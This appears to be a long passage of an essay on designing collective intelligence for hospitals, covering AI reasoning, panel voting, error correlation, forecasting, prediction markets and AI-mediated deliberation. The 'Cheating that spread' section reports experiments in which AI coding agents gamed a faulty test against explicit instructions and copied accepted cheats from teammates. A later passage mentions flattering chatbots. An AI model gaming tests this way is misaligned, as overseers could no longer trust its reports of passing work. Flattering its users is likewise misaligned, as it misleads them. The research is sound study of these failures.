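Useful patterns of self-questioning and changing perspective have already emerged inside individual AI models. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) collected the written reasoning of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other fields. They used another AI model to count questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between views and reconciliations of those views. After adjusting for text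 length and the problem being solved, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions followed by answers than that of a comparable model without the reasoning training, and 21 points more likely to contain changes of perspective.

Kim and colleagues tested whether this helped by using an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with conversational surprise, as in "Oh!". Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, while pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent.

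They then used rewards to train a small model on the game. The model had already learned from text, but had not been trained to follow instructions. Nine tenths of the reward was for a correct answer and one tenth was for putting the reasoning and answer in the right format, with nothing for debating. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent over 250 training steps. Self-questioning and conflict between perspectives became more common during training, and by step 120 the text read like two characters who called themselves "we". Reconciliation hardly increased, so the model seems to have opposed perspectives to each other more than it combined them.

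A little design made the models learn faster. Before reward training, some models were trained on worked solutions written as conversations, and others on monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 steps of reward training, the conversational version of one model reached about 38 percent accuracy and the monologue version 28 percent. For a second model, the scores at step 150 were 40 percent and 18 percent. In the first model family, however, a version without this initial training eventually caught up with the conversational one.

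The result is real but narrow. The training experiments used small models, mostly on puzzles whose answers a computer can check exactly. The models had also learned from human writing, which is full of arguments, so they had examples of debate to draw on. All the voices belonged to one model and shared the same knowledge, so the experiments did not test the situation that Hayek and the hidden-profile experiments address, in which each participant may have private information to contribute.

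### Cheating that spread

Groups of agents can develop bad habits just as readily. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. Honest agents either reported the fault or submitted correct code that failed the test, while cheating agents wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

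When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. He traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams whose instructions left it out cheated in 4 of 68.

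Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Many agents copied cheats even after they were rejected. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The record contained working code that passed an otherwise impossible test, so agents may have learned from it how to cheat as well as that cheating was allowed.

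Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the code of six neighbours. He planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network, and the system labelled no work as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The spread depended on the task, and on one of the experiment's two problems none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Agents with and without cheating neighbours may also have differed in other ways, so the experiments that changed only the label are stronger evidence of cause and effect.

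Warnings worked best early. When an honest agent named the faulty test in the team chat while the cheat had no label, 20 percent of agents cheated. When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite the same warning. In the networks, cheating was at 12 percent after three rounds when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30 percent when they stayed silent.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the figures don't measure how often cheating would start in ordinary use. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which harmful coordination arose without an experimenter planting it.

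### How the positions fare

The debates inside reasoning models support the case for emergence, since the models found a good method that nobody prescribed. But people did design the reward, which was hard to cheat because it depended on whether the arithmetic reached the target. Vaid's agents also had a simple signal of success, but it misled them because the test behind it was wrong. Whether a good method emerges seems to depend heavily on how well the group can check results.

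This also shows where Hayek's argument stops applying. Like a price, an "accepted" label lets others act on a judgement without knowing the reasons for it. But the price of tin reflects the judgements of many buyers and sellers who lose money if they are wrong, whereas the label came from a single automated test, with no penalty when it was wrong. A bad signal of this kind does more damage when a group relies on it more heavily.

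The evidence for institutional alignment is mixed. One sentence in the rules changed how agents behaved even though their underlying model stayed the same, as Evans and colleagues would predict. The evidence is weaker for their claim that a role matters more than who or what fills it. When an accepted cheat was visible, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while several OpenAI models in the same position usually cheated. Adding a checking role was not enough either, because the reviewer caught almost every cheat but left the code where others could copy it.

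The cheating in Vaid's teams occurred despite a designed record, a designed acceptance rule and an explicit ban on cheating. An informal norm grew up around the acceptance rule and overrode the ban. Törnberg argues more generally that institutions are partly designed and partly emerge from how members interact, so a designer has to study both.

Ostrom's work suggests giving the members who notice a problem some power over the rule that causes it. Vaid recommends something similar, which is to let honest agents reverse an acceptance. He also recommends hidden tests that code must pass before the system accepts it. He did not test either idea, and agents who could reverse decisions might misuse that power. Campbell's advice is the easiest to defend here, because few designers would have guessed how much one sentence about acceptance mattered until somebody tried removing it.

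### Goals, rules and methods

Much of the argument is easier to settle if a hospital decides separately whether to set the group's goals, whether to set its rules, and whether to prescribe its methods. It can do some of these without doing the others.

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared ways of organising AI agents on 25,000 tasks, using eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The best arrangement fixed the order in which agents worked but let each agent choose its own role. It did 14 percent better than central coordination and 44 percent better than full autonomy. Eight agents invented 5,006 different roles, and agents sometimes chose to skip a task. With less capable models, rigid structure did better than autonomy. No people took part, so the percentages may not carry over to teams that include people, but the experiment shows that a fixed working order and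 self-chosen roles can work well together.

People should set goals explicitly. The July 2026 incident shows what can happen when agents develop shared goals of their own, and a group can be skilled at a task without knowing whether it is worth doing. Törnberg argues that humans must keep authority over purposes and acceptable risks, and that those who hold this authority must answer to the people affected.

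A group needs a few firm rules, above all about what it accepts as settled, who can see which information, and who can reverse a decision. Törnberg draws on Ostrom's distinction between three kinds of rules: operational rules govern everyday conduct, collective-choice rules govern how members change the operational rules, and constitutional rules settle who has the authority to decide. A hospital that writes only operational rules, for example, will have trouble correcting them. Fixed rules can still leave participation open. In Community Notes, volunteers write the notes and a published formula determines which ones appear.

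**Methods** are the best candidates for emergence, provided that the group can check results and undo mistakes, and its members are able enough to choose well. A doctor can usually decide for herself what to ask a diagnostic AI and in what order. But when she gives a dangerous drug, a mistake may be irreversible by the time anyone sees the result, so it makes sense to prescribe the steps, including having a second person check the dose. A weaker AI model may also need prescribed steps that a stronger one could do without, so the hospital should reconsider what it prescribes whenever it changes models.

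### Signs that a design is too rigid or too loose

No formula gives the right amount of structure, but the arguments and experiments above suggest what to look for.

| Where to look | Too rigid | Too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday practice | Staff work in their own way and fill in the required form afterwards | The procedure depends on who is on shift |
| Local knowledge | A nurse can see that the protocol does not fit a patient but may not depart from it | A nurse departs from the protocol and nobody else learns why |
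| Accepted work | The ward rejects sound diagnoses because someone skipped a formality | Diagnoses pass the usual check but fail an unannounced one |
| Objections | Changing a bad rule takes months | Anyone can object, but nobody has the power to reverse a decision |
| Goals | Managers defend a target after it has stopped helping patients | Staff or agents pursue targets that nobody approved |

An institution can show signs from both columns. Vaid's teams had a strict ban on cheating but a very loose standard for accepting work, and a stricter ban would not have fixed the faulty test. A hospital in that position should tighten the acceptance rule and leave the rest alone. If it has several wards, it can first try the change in a few chosen at random, after agreeing on what result would make it change back.

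## Collecting and combining independent judgements

A hospital ward can combine the judgements of several people and AI systems into one diagnosis in five steps. It chooses members who are likely to make different mistakes, records each member's judgement privately, lets them confer if discussion is likely to help, combines their judgements by a rule fixed beforehand, and scores the result once it knows the true diagnosis. Recording comes before discussion because a doctor who has already heard the others' judgements can no longer give an independent one.

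### What independence is worth

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the argument for large panels in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that voters choose between two answers, that each voter is right more often than not, and that their errors are independent, so knowing that one voter is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is. Under those conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty.

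If five doctors judge a case independently and each has a 70 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right 83.7 percent of the time. This is the sum of the probabilities that all five are right (0.7⁵ = 0.168), that exactly four are (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360) and that exactly three are (10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309). The theorem also works in reverse. If a case is so misleading that each doctor has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right 31.7 percent of the time, and a bigger panel would do even worse.

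The members of real panels usually don't judge independently. Statisticians measure this with the correlation between members' errors, r, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when members always err together. If one vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance for correlated votes as (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). An average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes would have the same variance, and statisticians call this number the effective number of votes. Ten copies of a model with r = 0.6 are equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent votes. A thousand copies are equivalent to about 1.67, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

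The formula describes the precision of the average vote, but the majority's accuracy also depends on how often three or more members fail at once. Zhang (2026) makes this point about panels of three in *Unanimously Bullish*.

### Choosing members who fail differently

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine AI judges on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was 72.0 percent accurate, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member and an estimated 94 percent or so for independent judges with the same individual error rates. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges. Asking them to reason step by step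 raised the correlation to 0.46.

Other panels have done worse. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates a correlation of about 0.52 among five models, so the five counted as 1.6 independent models. Zhang collected daily calls to buy or sell large US stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek and found a correlation of 0.96, so the three counted as 1.03. Nearly all their joint calls were unanimous recommendations to buy, so all three were right when a stock rose and wrong when it fell. Zhang's data cover only 24 stocks, mostly in technology, over nine months, so 0.96 is probably extreme.

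People share errors too. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants who diagnosed cancer without AI were right 67.8 percent of the time. Simulated committees of these participants were right 70.5 percent of the time, but would have reached 75.6 percent if their errors had been independent. AI help during the task made participants' remaining errors more varied, even though they consulted the same system. This would not happen if people simply copied the system's answers.

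For forecasts given as probabilities, there is an exact formula for what variety contributes. Take squared error, which the Brier score averages over questions. Each member's error is the gap between her forecast and the crowd's average, plus the gap between that average and the outcome. When one squares this sum and averages it over all members, the cross term disappears, because deviations from an average add up to zero. The result is:

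crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance between the members' forecasts and the crowd's. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a clot at 0.9, an AI system puts it at 0.5, and the patient does have a clot. The crowd's forecast is the average, 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09. The individual squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Both forecasts are 0.2 from the crowd's, so diversity is 0.04. The crowd's error equals the average individual error minus diversity (0.09 = 0.13 − 0.04).

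The crowd can therefore never do worse than its members do on average, but it can do much worse than its best member, here the doctor. Adding diversity does not always help. If a third member says 0.1, diversity rises to 0.107, but the average individual error rises to 0.357 and the crowd's error to 0.25. A useful new member is about as accurate as the others but makes mistakes on different cases.

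To find panel members who tend to make different mistakes, a ward can recruit from other specialties or combine people with AI models. It can also give members different evidence, so that one reads the scan and another reads only the notes. Using models from several AI companies is less dependable, since the two judges in each of the three most correlated pairs among the nine came from different companies. The ward can check its choice by calculating the panel's effective number of independent votes on past cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* advises caution when that number is less than half the size of the panel.

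### Recording judgements before anyone sees the others

Each group member should write down an answer, a probability and the main reasons. When a doctor works with an AI system, the software should hide the system's output until she has saved her own view. In most hospitals that use AI as an adviser, the system recommends first and a person then decides, so they would have to reverse that order.

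Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the usual practice of giving a person AI advice with a "hybrid confirmation tree". In the tree, one person and the AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues simulated the tree using 10 existing datasets, which contained more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

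The difference came from how people handled disagreement. When the AI system correctly contradicted a person, people who saw its advice adopted it only 34 percent of the time, while tiebreakers working alone chose the correct answer 71 percent of the time. When the system was wrong, tiebreakers chose correctly in 47 percent of disagreements, while people who saw the advice kept their own correct answer in 80 percent. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI systems were right in 77 percent of cases. In a ward with a less accurate system, the result might be reversed.

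In effect, the tree is a three-member majority vote that calls the third voter only when the first two disagree, which happened in 22 to 49 percent of cases depending on the dataset. Condorcet's arithmetic can therefore show roughly when the tree stops being more accurate than the AI system alone. If people are right 70 percent of the time and all errors are independent, the tree does better only while the system's accuracy is below about 84.5 percent. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, the tree is right 86.8 percent of the time. A hospital might still accept the lower accuracy and involve two people so that somebody is answerable.

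Private recording has failed if doctors see the AI's list of diagnoses before recording their own view. Timestamps can reveal this, and so can a sudden rise in how often doctors' first entries match the AI's top diagnosis.

### When to let members confer

Discussion can bring out facts that only one member knows, which is the difficult part of solving a hidden profile, but it can also remove the variety that makes a crowd accurate. In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2011), reviewed by Hemmatian and colleagues, people estimated factual quantities several times, and some saw other people's estimates between rounds. Among those who did, estimates converged, but the group's answer did not become more accurate.

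The diversity formula shows how that can happen. If the doctor who said 0.9 and the AI system that said 0.5 both move to 0.7, the crowd's error stays at 0.09. The discussion may seem to have worked, because the average individual error falls from 0.13 to 0.09, but diversity falls by the same amount, to zero.

Who talks to whom also affects how well a group solves problems. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked people to guess numbers that earned points according to a hidden rule, while they watched their neighbours' guesses and scores. Tight networks did better on easy rules, where scores had a single peak and better guesses led steadily towards it, while loose networks did better on hard rules, where scores had several peaks or one that was difficult to find. However, Mason and Watts (2012) ran a similar search task with groups of 16 and found that better-connected networks outperformed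 sparser ones even on a complicated problem. These mixed results are a reason to test sparse communication before adopting it as a general rule.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman built a model in which full communication can mislead a group even when its members reason perfectly from their evidence. The members might be doctors choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better. Each doctor uses whichever treatment she currently thinks is best, then updates her belief using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. If every doctor sees all the results, an early run of bad luck can persuade them all to drop the new treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If they are connected in a ring, so that each sees only two neighbours' results, somebody is more likely to keep trying the new treatment,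 and the group takes longer to agree but settles on the better treatment more often.

In later simulations by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), the ring's advantage appeared mainly when there were few members, little data per round and only a small difference between the treatments. Outside those conditions, limiting communication mostly wasted time.

A ward has the best reason to limit communication when a question is hard, evidence is thin and a decision can wait. It can also increase communication over time. Hemmatian and colleagues cite research in which networks that gradually became denser could beat any fixed network, because members explored alone first and pooled their findings later. A simple version is for members to record a private judgement, share facts but not conclusions, and then record a second private judgement. Comparing the two sets of records shows whether the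 meeting helped. It didn't help if, over many cases, confidence rose and the spread narrowed but the average judgement got no closer to the truth.

### Combining the judgements

Majority voting is simple but doesn't account for how confident each person is. Averaging people's probabilities does, though one extreme forecast can distort the result. Taking the median limits the effect of extreme forecasts, but the result may not reflect something that only one member has noticed.

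None of these rules accounts for how much evidence the members share. Suppose a patient has a 50 percent chance of having a clot before any testing, and three doctors each arrive at 70 percent from independent tests. Each test multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they raise the odds to 12.7 to 1, or about 93 percent. If all three doctors read the same test, the right answer is still 70 percent. A plain average gives 70 percent in both cases, so it is too low when the tests are independent.

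Weighting judgements by past accuracy can help, as in Zöller and colleagues' diagnosis study. Software first matched each diagnosis to a standard medical code, so that synonyms counted as the same illness. A source's first choice then received that source's full weight, its second choice half, its third choice a third, and so on. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases. To keep the test fair, Zöller and colleagues set the weights using a fifth of the cases and measured accuracy on the rest.

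Suppose a doctor with a weight of 1 ranks pneumonia first and a clot second, and a model with a weight of 1.2 ranks them the other way round. Pneumonia scores 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 and the clot scores 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, so the clot tops the group's list.

Individual physicians left the right diagnosis off their lists in 49 percent of cases, and the models did so in 34 to 54 percent. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Groups of five physicians named the right diagnosis in 55 to 65 percent of the cases a model missed, while a model named it in only 17 to 32 percent of the cases such a group missed. The models also agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong. Zöller and colleagues think the gain would probably be smaller in ordinary practice, because the cases may have been chosen for their teaching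 value and may include too few routine ones.

Pooling physicians' diagnoses also improves accuracy without AI. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, used data from the same diagnosis platform and found that the combined lists of as few as two physicians were more accurate than individual physicians' lists. Accuracy increased with group size up to nine physicians, and groups of non-specialists were more accurate than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field.

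Weighting schemes can do little for a panel whose members tend to be wrong on the same cases. Among the nine AI judges, the standard methods that gave stable results closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions. If a panel is repeatedly less accurate than its best member on new cases, the ward should use that member alone or combine it with judges who make different mistakes.

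### Scoring people and machines as forecasters

Judgements can be scored only once the outcome is known, which in medicine can take years or never happen. Forecasting tournaments have outcomes within months, and nobody can look up the answers beforehand because the questions are about the future. The tournaments also show how quickly AI members have improved.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of its ten best-performing AI systems, or bots, with ten expert forecasters it calls Pros. In spring 2026 both teams answered the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The scores below are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

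| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. The best individual people still have an edge, since four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

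In the spring, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, better than the top bot alone, which scored −4.51. Accuracy fell with larger teams, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus attributes the decline to the lower skill of the bots added last, so a designer needs scores to decide which forecasters to leave out as well as how much weight to give the rest.

Evidence from ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), is harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in an earlier round the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several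 systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026.

The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that steadily improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), argues that a good score on some ForecastBench questions may mostly reflect staying close to the market price. These questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters receive the current price with each one. None of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 demonstrably beat that price.

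The Metaculus results are better evidence that AI has caught up, because people and bots forecast the same events at the same time. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents also held five of the top ten places in the platform's open summer competition in August, though de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

Averaging works best when two equally accurate teams err on different questions. The Pros did better than the bots on 64 percent of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which suggests that the teams had different strengths. The tournament did not test a joint forecast.

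Older evidence supports combining human and AI forecasts. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports that Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) found the combined forecasts of 12 language models about as accurate as those of a human crowd on 31 questions. They also showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median forecast. Both models' forecasts improved, but a simple average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than the revised ones. Those models are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the gain may have changed. The result still favours keeping human and machine forecasts separate until they are combined.

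### Prediction markets and AI traders

In a prediction market, traders' stakes determine how much their judgements count. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If the price is 60 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 70 percent chance, she expects to make 10 cents on each contract she buys. Her buying pushes the price up, people who think it is now too high sell to her, and the price settles when nobody wants to trade further.

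In a simple model where all traders bet to make their money grow as fast as possible in the long run, the price equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If one trader has $300 and believes the chance is 80 percent, and another has $100 and believes it is 40 percent, the price is 70 cents. If the event happens, they end up with about $343 and $57. The more accurate trader's share of the money rises from 75 to 86 percent, so her belief counts for more next time. This adjusts the weights without anyone having to score the traders' forecasts, but a lucky bet shifts them as much as a skilful one.

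Traders in a market can see the price, which depends on other traders' judgements, so they do not record their own judgements independently. But the market pays people to disagree with the price when they know something it does not yet reflect. This incentive is weak when there are few traders or little money, because correcting a wrong price earns almost nothing.

AI traders could help with that, because they can follow thousands of small markets cheaply and react to news within seconds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports claims by founders of AI trading ventures that their systems have made large profits on prediction markets. If the profits are real and last, the systems are probably correcting prices that human traders got wrong.

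Shared errors are the main danger. If a hundred AI traders have an error correlation of 0.9, they count as about 1.1 independent traders, yet the market looks busy and its price seems to reflect the view of a crowd. Zhang's three models almost always recommended buying the same stocks, which shows how this could happen, although the study did not measure effects on prices. Copying could make the problem worse. An AI trader that starts from the current price adds little information, and if other systems treat its trades as fresh evidence, an early mistake can last longer.

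People with local knowledge may also stop trading if they expect to lose to faster machines. In a hospital's internal market on whether a ward will be full by Friday, the best information might come from a nurse who knows that three patients are about to go home. The hospital could ask staff for private forecasts before showing them the price, and later check whether the average forecast or the price was more accurate. If the average is regularly more accurate, the market is failing to capture what the staff know.

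## Using AI to prepare and mediate small-group deliberation

Doctors, nurses and managers who disagree about whether to close a hospital's night clinic can't check which answer is right, so they have to exchange reasons. In this kind of deliberation, AI can help people prepare before they talk, or it can act as a mediator that drafts statements or guides discussion to help the group find common ground.

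### Reflecting with a chatbot before the discussion

People who think about a contested policy alone often just rehearse their reasons for what they already believe. Li and colleagues tested whether spending the same few minutes with a chatbot would be more useful. Each of the 1,173 US participants considered one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring some people to work or study to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

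Everyone first read a short neutral briefing. For the next seven minutes, some participants talked with the chatbot, some wrote answers to three reflection questions, and the rest watched an unrelated video. They then formed 391 groups of three, each of people who had prepared the same way, and discussed the policy by text for ten minutes without AI.

The chatbot and the written questions both covered what people thought and why, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone on the other side might argue. The chatbot could also respond to what people wrote. Its instructions were to ask once for the main reason behind a view and then move on. It could ask how the policy would work in practice or raise one competing consideration, but not a string of objections that might make people defensive. It had to stay neutral, keep its replies to two or three sentences, and use the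 last two minutes to help people sum up. If a manager expected closing the night clinic to save money, such a chatbot might ask which costs would actually disappear.

Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher on the Discourse Quality Index than groups that had watched the video (Cohen's d = 0.31) and groups that had written alone (d = 0.27). Both effects are fairly small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.31 means that about 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with 50 percent if the chatbot had no effect. Writing alone brought no detectable improvement over the video.

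The gain was largest in the 303 groups whose members started on opposing sides, where the chatbot groups did better than the video groups by d = 0.38. Groups without opposing sides did about equally well in all three conditions, but there were only 88 of them in total, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Before the discussion, chatbot users reported slightly more empathy for their opponents, and a better understanding of their opponents' reasons, than people who had written alone. Most such differences faded after the discussion. The chatbot also made people change their minds sooner, but not by more. During the preparation stage, 30.1 percent of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17.4 percent of those who watched the video. By the end, ratings had changed by an average of 0.73 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale in all three conditions, and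 the direction of change did not differ either. This is some evidence that the chatbot did not steer people.

The same Google model ran the chatbot and graded the discussions, so the chatbot may have taught people to write in a style that the model rewards. Li and colleagues compared its grades with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. They did not measure whether groups reached better decisions. Each session lasted only about half an hour, so the experiment can't show whether the benefits last. It also doesn't show what happens when only one or two members of a group prepare, which is what a hospital should expect.

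An ordinary chatbot may not work as well, because it tends to agree with its user. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reviews experiments in which flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also saw these chatbots as unbiased.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a joint statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, took a different approach. Their Habermas Machine meets each participant separately and in writing, much as some human mediators hold private sessions with each side, and then proposes a statement that the whole group might endorse. Groups usually had about five members, and each question took around 15 minutes:

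1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, judging by what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the leading candidates.
5. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
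6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The system drafts revised statements using the critiques, and the group ranks those too.
8. Each person chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule strongly affects which statement wins. The Schulze method, one rule that suits this design, compares statements in pairs. Suppose five hospital staff consider three statements: close the night clinic (A), open it three nights a week (B), or keep it open every night (C). Two managers rank them A, B, C. Two doctors rank them C, B, A, and a nurse ranks them B, C, A. If only first choices counted, B would come last with one vote. But the doctors and the nurse prefer B to A, and the managers and the nurse prefer B to C, so B wins both comparisons three to two and the Schulze method selects it.

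This kind of rule favours statements that most people can accept over those that a faction loves. It also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when a model can produce dozens of them. When Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election had the largest effect on how strongly people endorsed the statements.

### What the experiments found

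The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Most came from an online recruitment platform. A separate demographically representative sample took part in a virtual citizens' assembly, which replicated the main results.

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer (about 126 words compared with 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant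 difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The AI modestly outperformed newly trained amateur mediators. Professional mediators might have done better than the amateurs, whose statements did not go through a round of critiques.

The critiques seem to help. In three more sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it for longer, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the system used them for only some of the revised statements. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

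AI mediation also left groups less divided, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. The researchers measured division by the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed, with a wider gap meaning less division. In a group of five that splits three to two, the gap is 20 percentage points, and it grows to 60 if one member of the minority changes sides. The gap therefore widens when a minority gives way, whatever the reason, and Sharoff (2026) notes in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* that people were more likely to move towards the majority view.

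*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, explains that the first drafts of the group statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them, while the revised statements tended to give minority views more than their share. This may be because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it. A minority could therefore gain space in the statement while losing supporters in the group. The extra weight protects people whom a vote would ignore, but it could also reward anyone who learns to write forceful critiques.

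The follow-up also acknowledges that the models' opacity can undermine legitimacy, because participants have to trust that the system derived the statement faithfully from what they wrote. If the ranking model misreads the views of a nurse who writes briefly or in her second language, it effectively miscounts her vote, and she may never know. Tessler and colleagues call for tools that continuously check whether the system treats people fairly.

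### Objections to machine-written agreement

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it is morally inclusive. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, add that the system misuses Habermas's name, because he did not think that deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. In practice, staff achieve something when they come to understand exactly why they disagree about the clinic, but a system that aims for endorsement isn't designed to count this as success.

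As a partial answer, Tessler and colleagues (2024) argue that people need some agreement to act together, and they describe common ground as a pool of shared information that can inform later proposals. This reasoning holds if the hospital treats the statement as an interim record, but not if a manager presents it as the staff's decision. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) suggests that every draft include a line listing unresolved conflicts between values, that participants be able to challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and that people ratify the final text and be able to veto it. These safeguards are proposed for testing, and there are no results yet.

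A second objection is that the design builds in a narrow theory of democracy. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the design overvalues agreement, keeps participation private, and reduces people's role to producing and rating opinions. Participants also did not choose the questions. A language model proposed them, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments.

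Tessler and colleagues reply in their 2026 follow-up that designers can openly change how the system combines rankings, for example to give minorities more weight. An earlier version of the system was tested with rules that ranged from counting everyone's preferences equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. But changing the voting rule doesn't give participants control over the question. A hospital could solve that by letting staff write the question. Any other format, including a meeting chaired by the most senior doctor, would also build in some theory.

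The loss of direct contact is harder to fix. In *Computation and Deliberation*, on BLOG@CACM, the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines people in separate pods who talk only to the machine, and doubts that this counts as deliberation. He points out that the 2024 experiments measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to trust, respect or empathise with one another.

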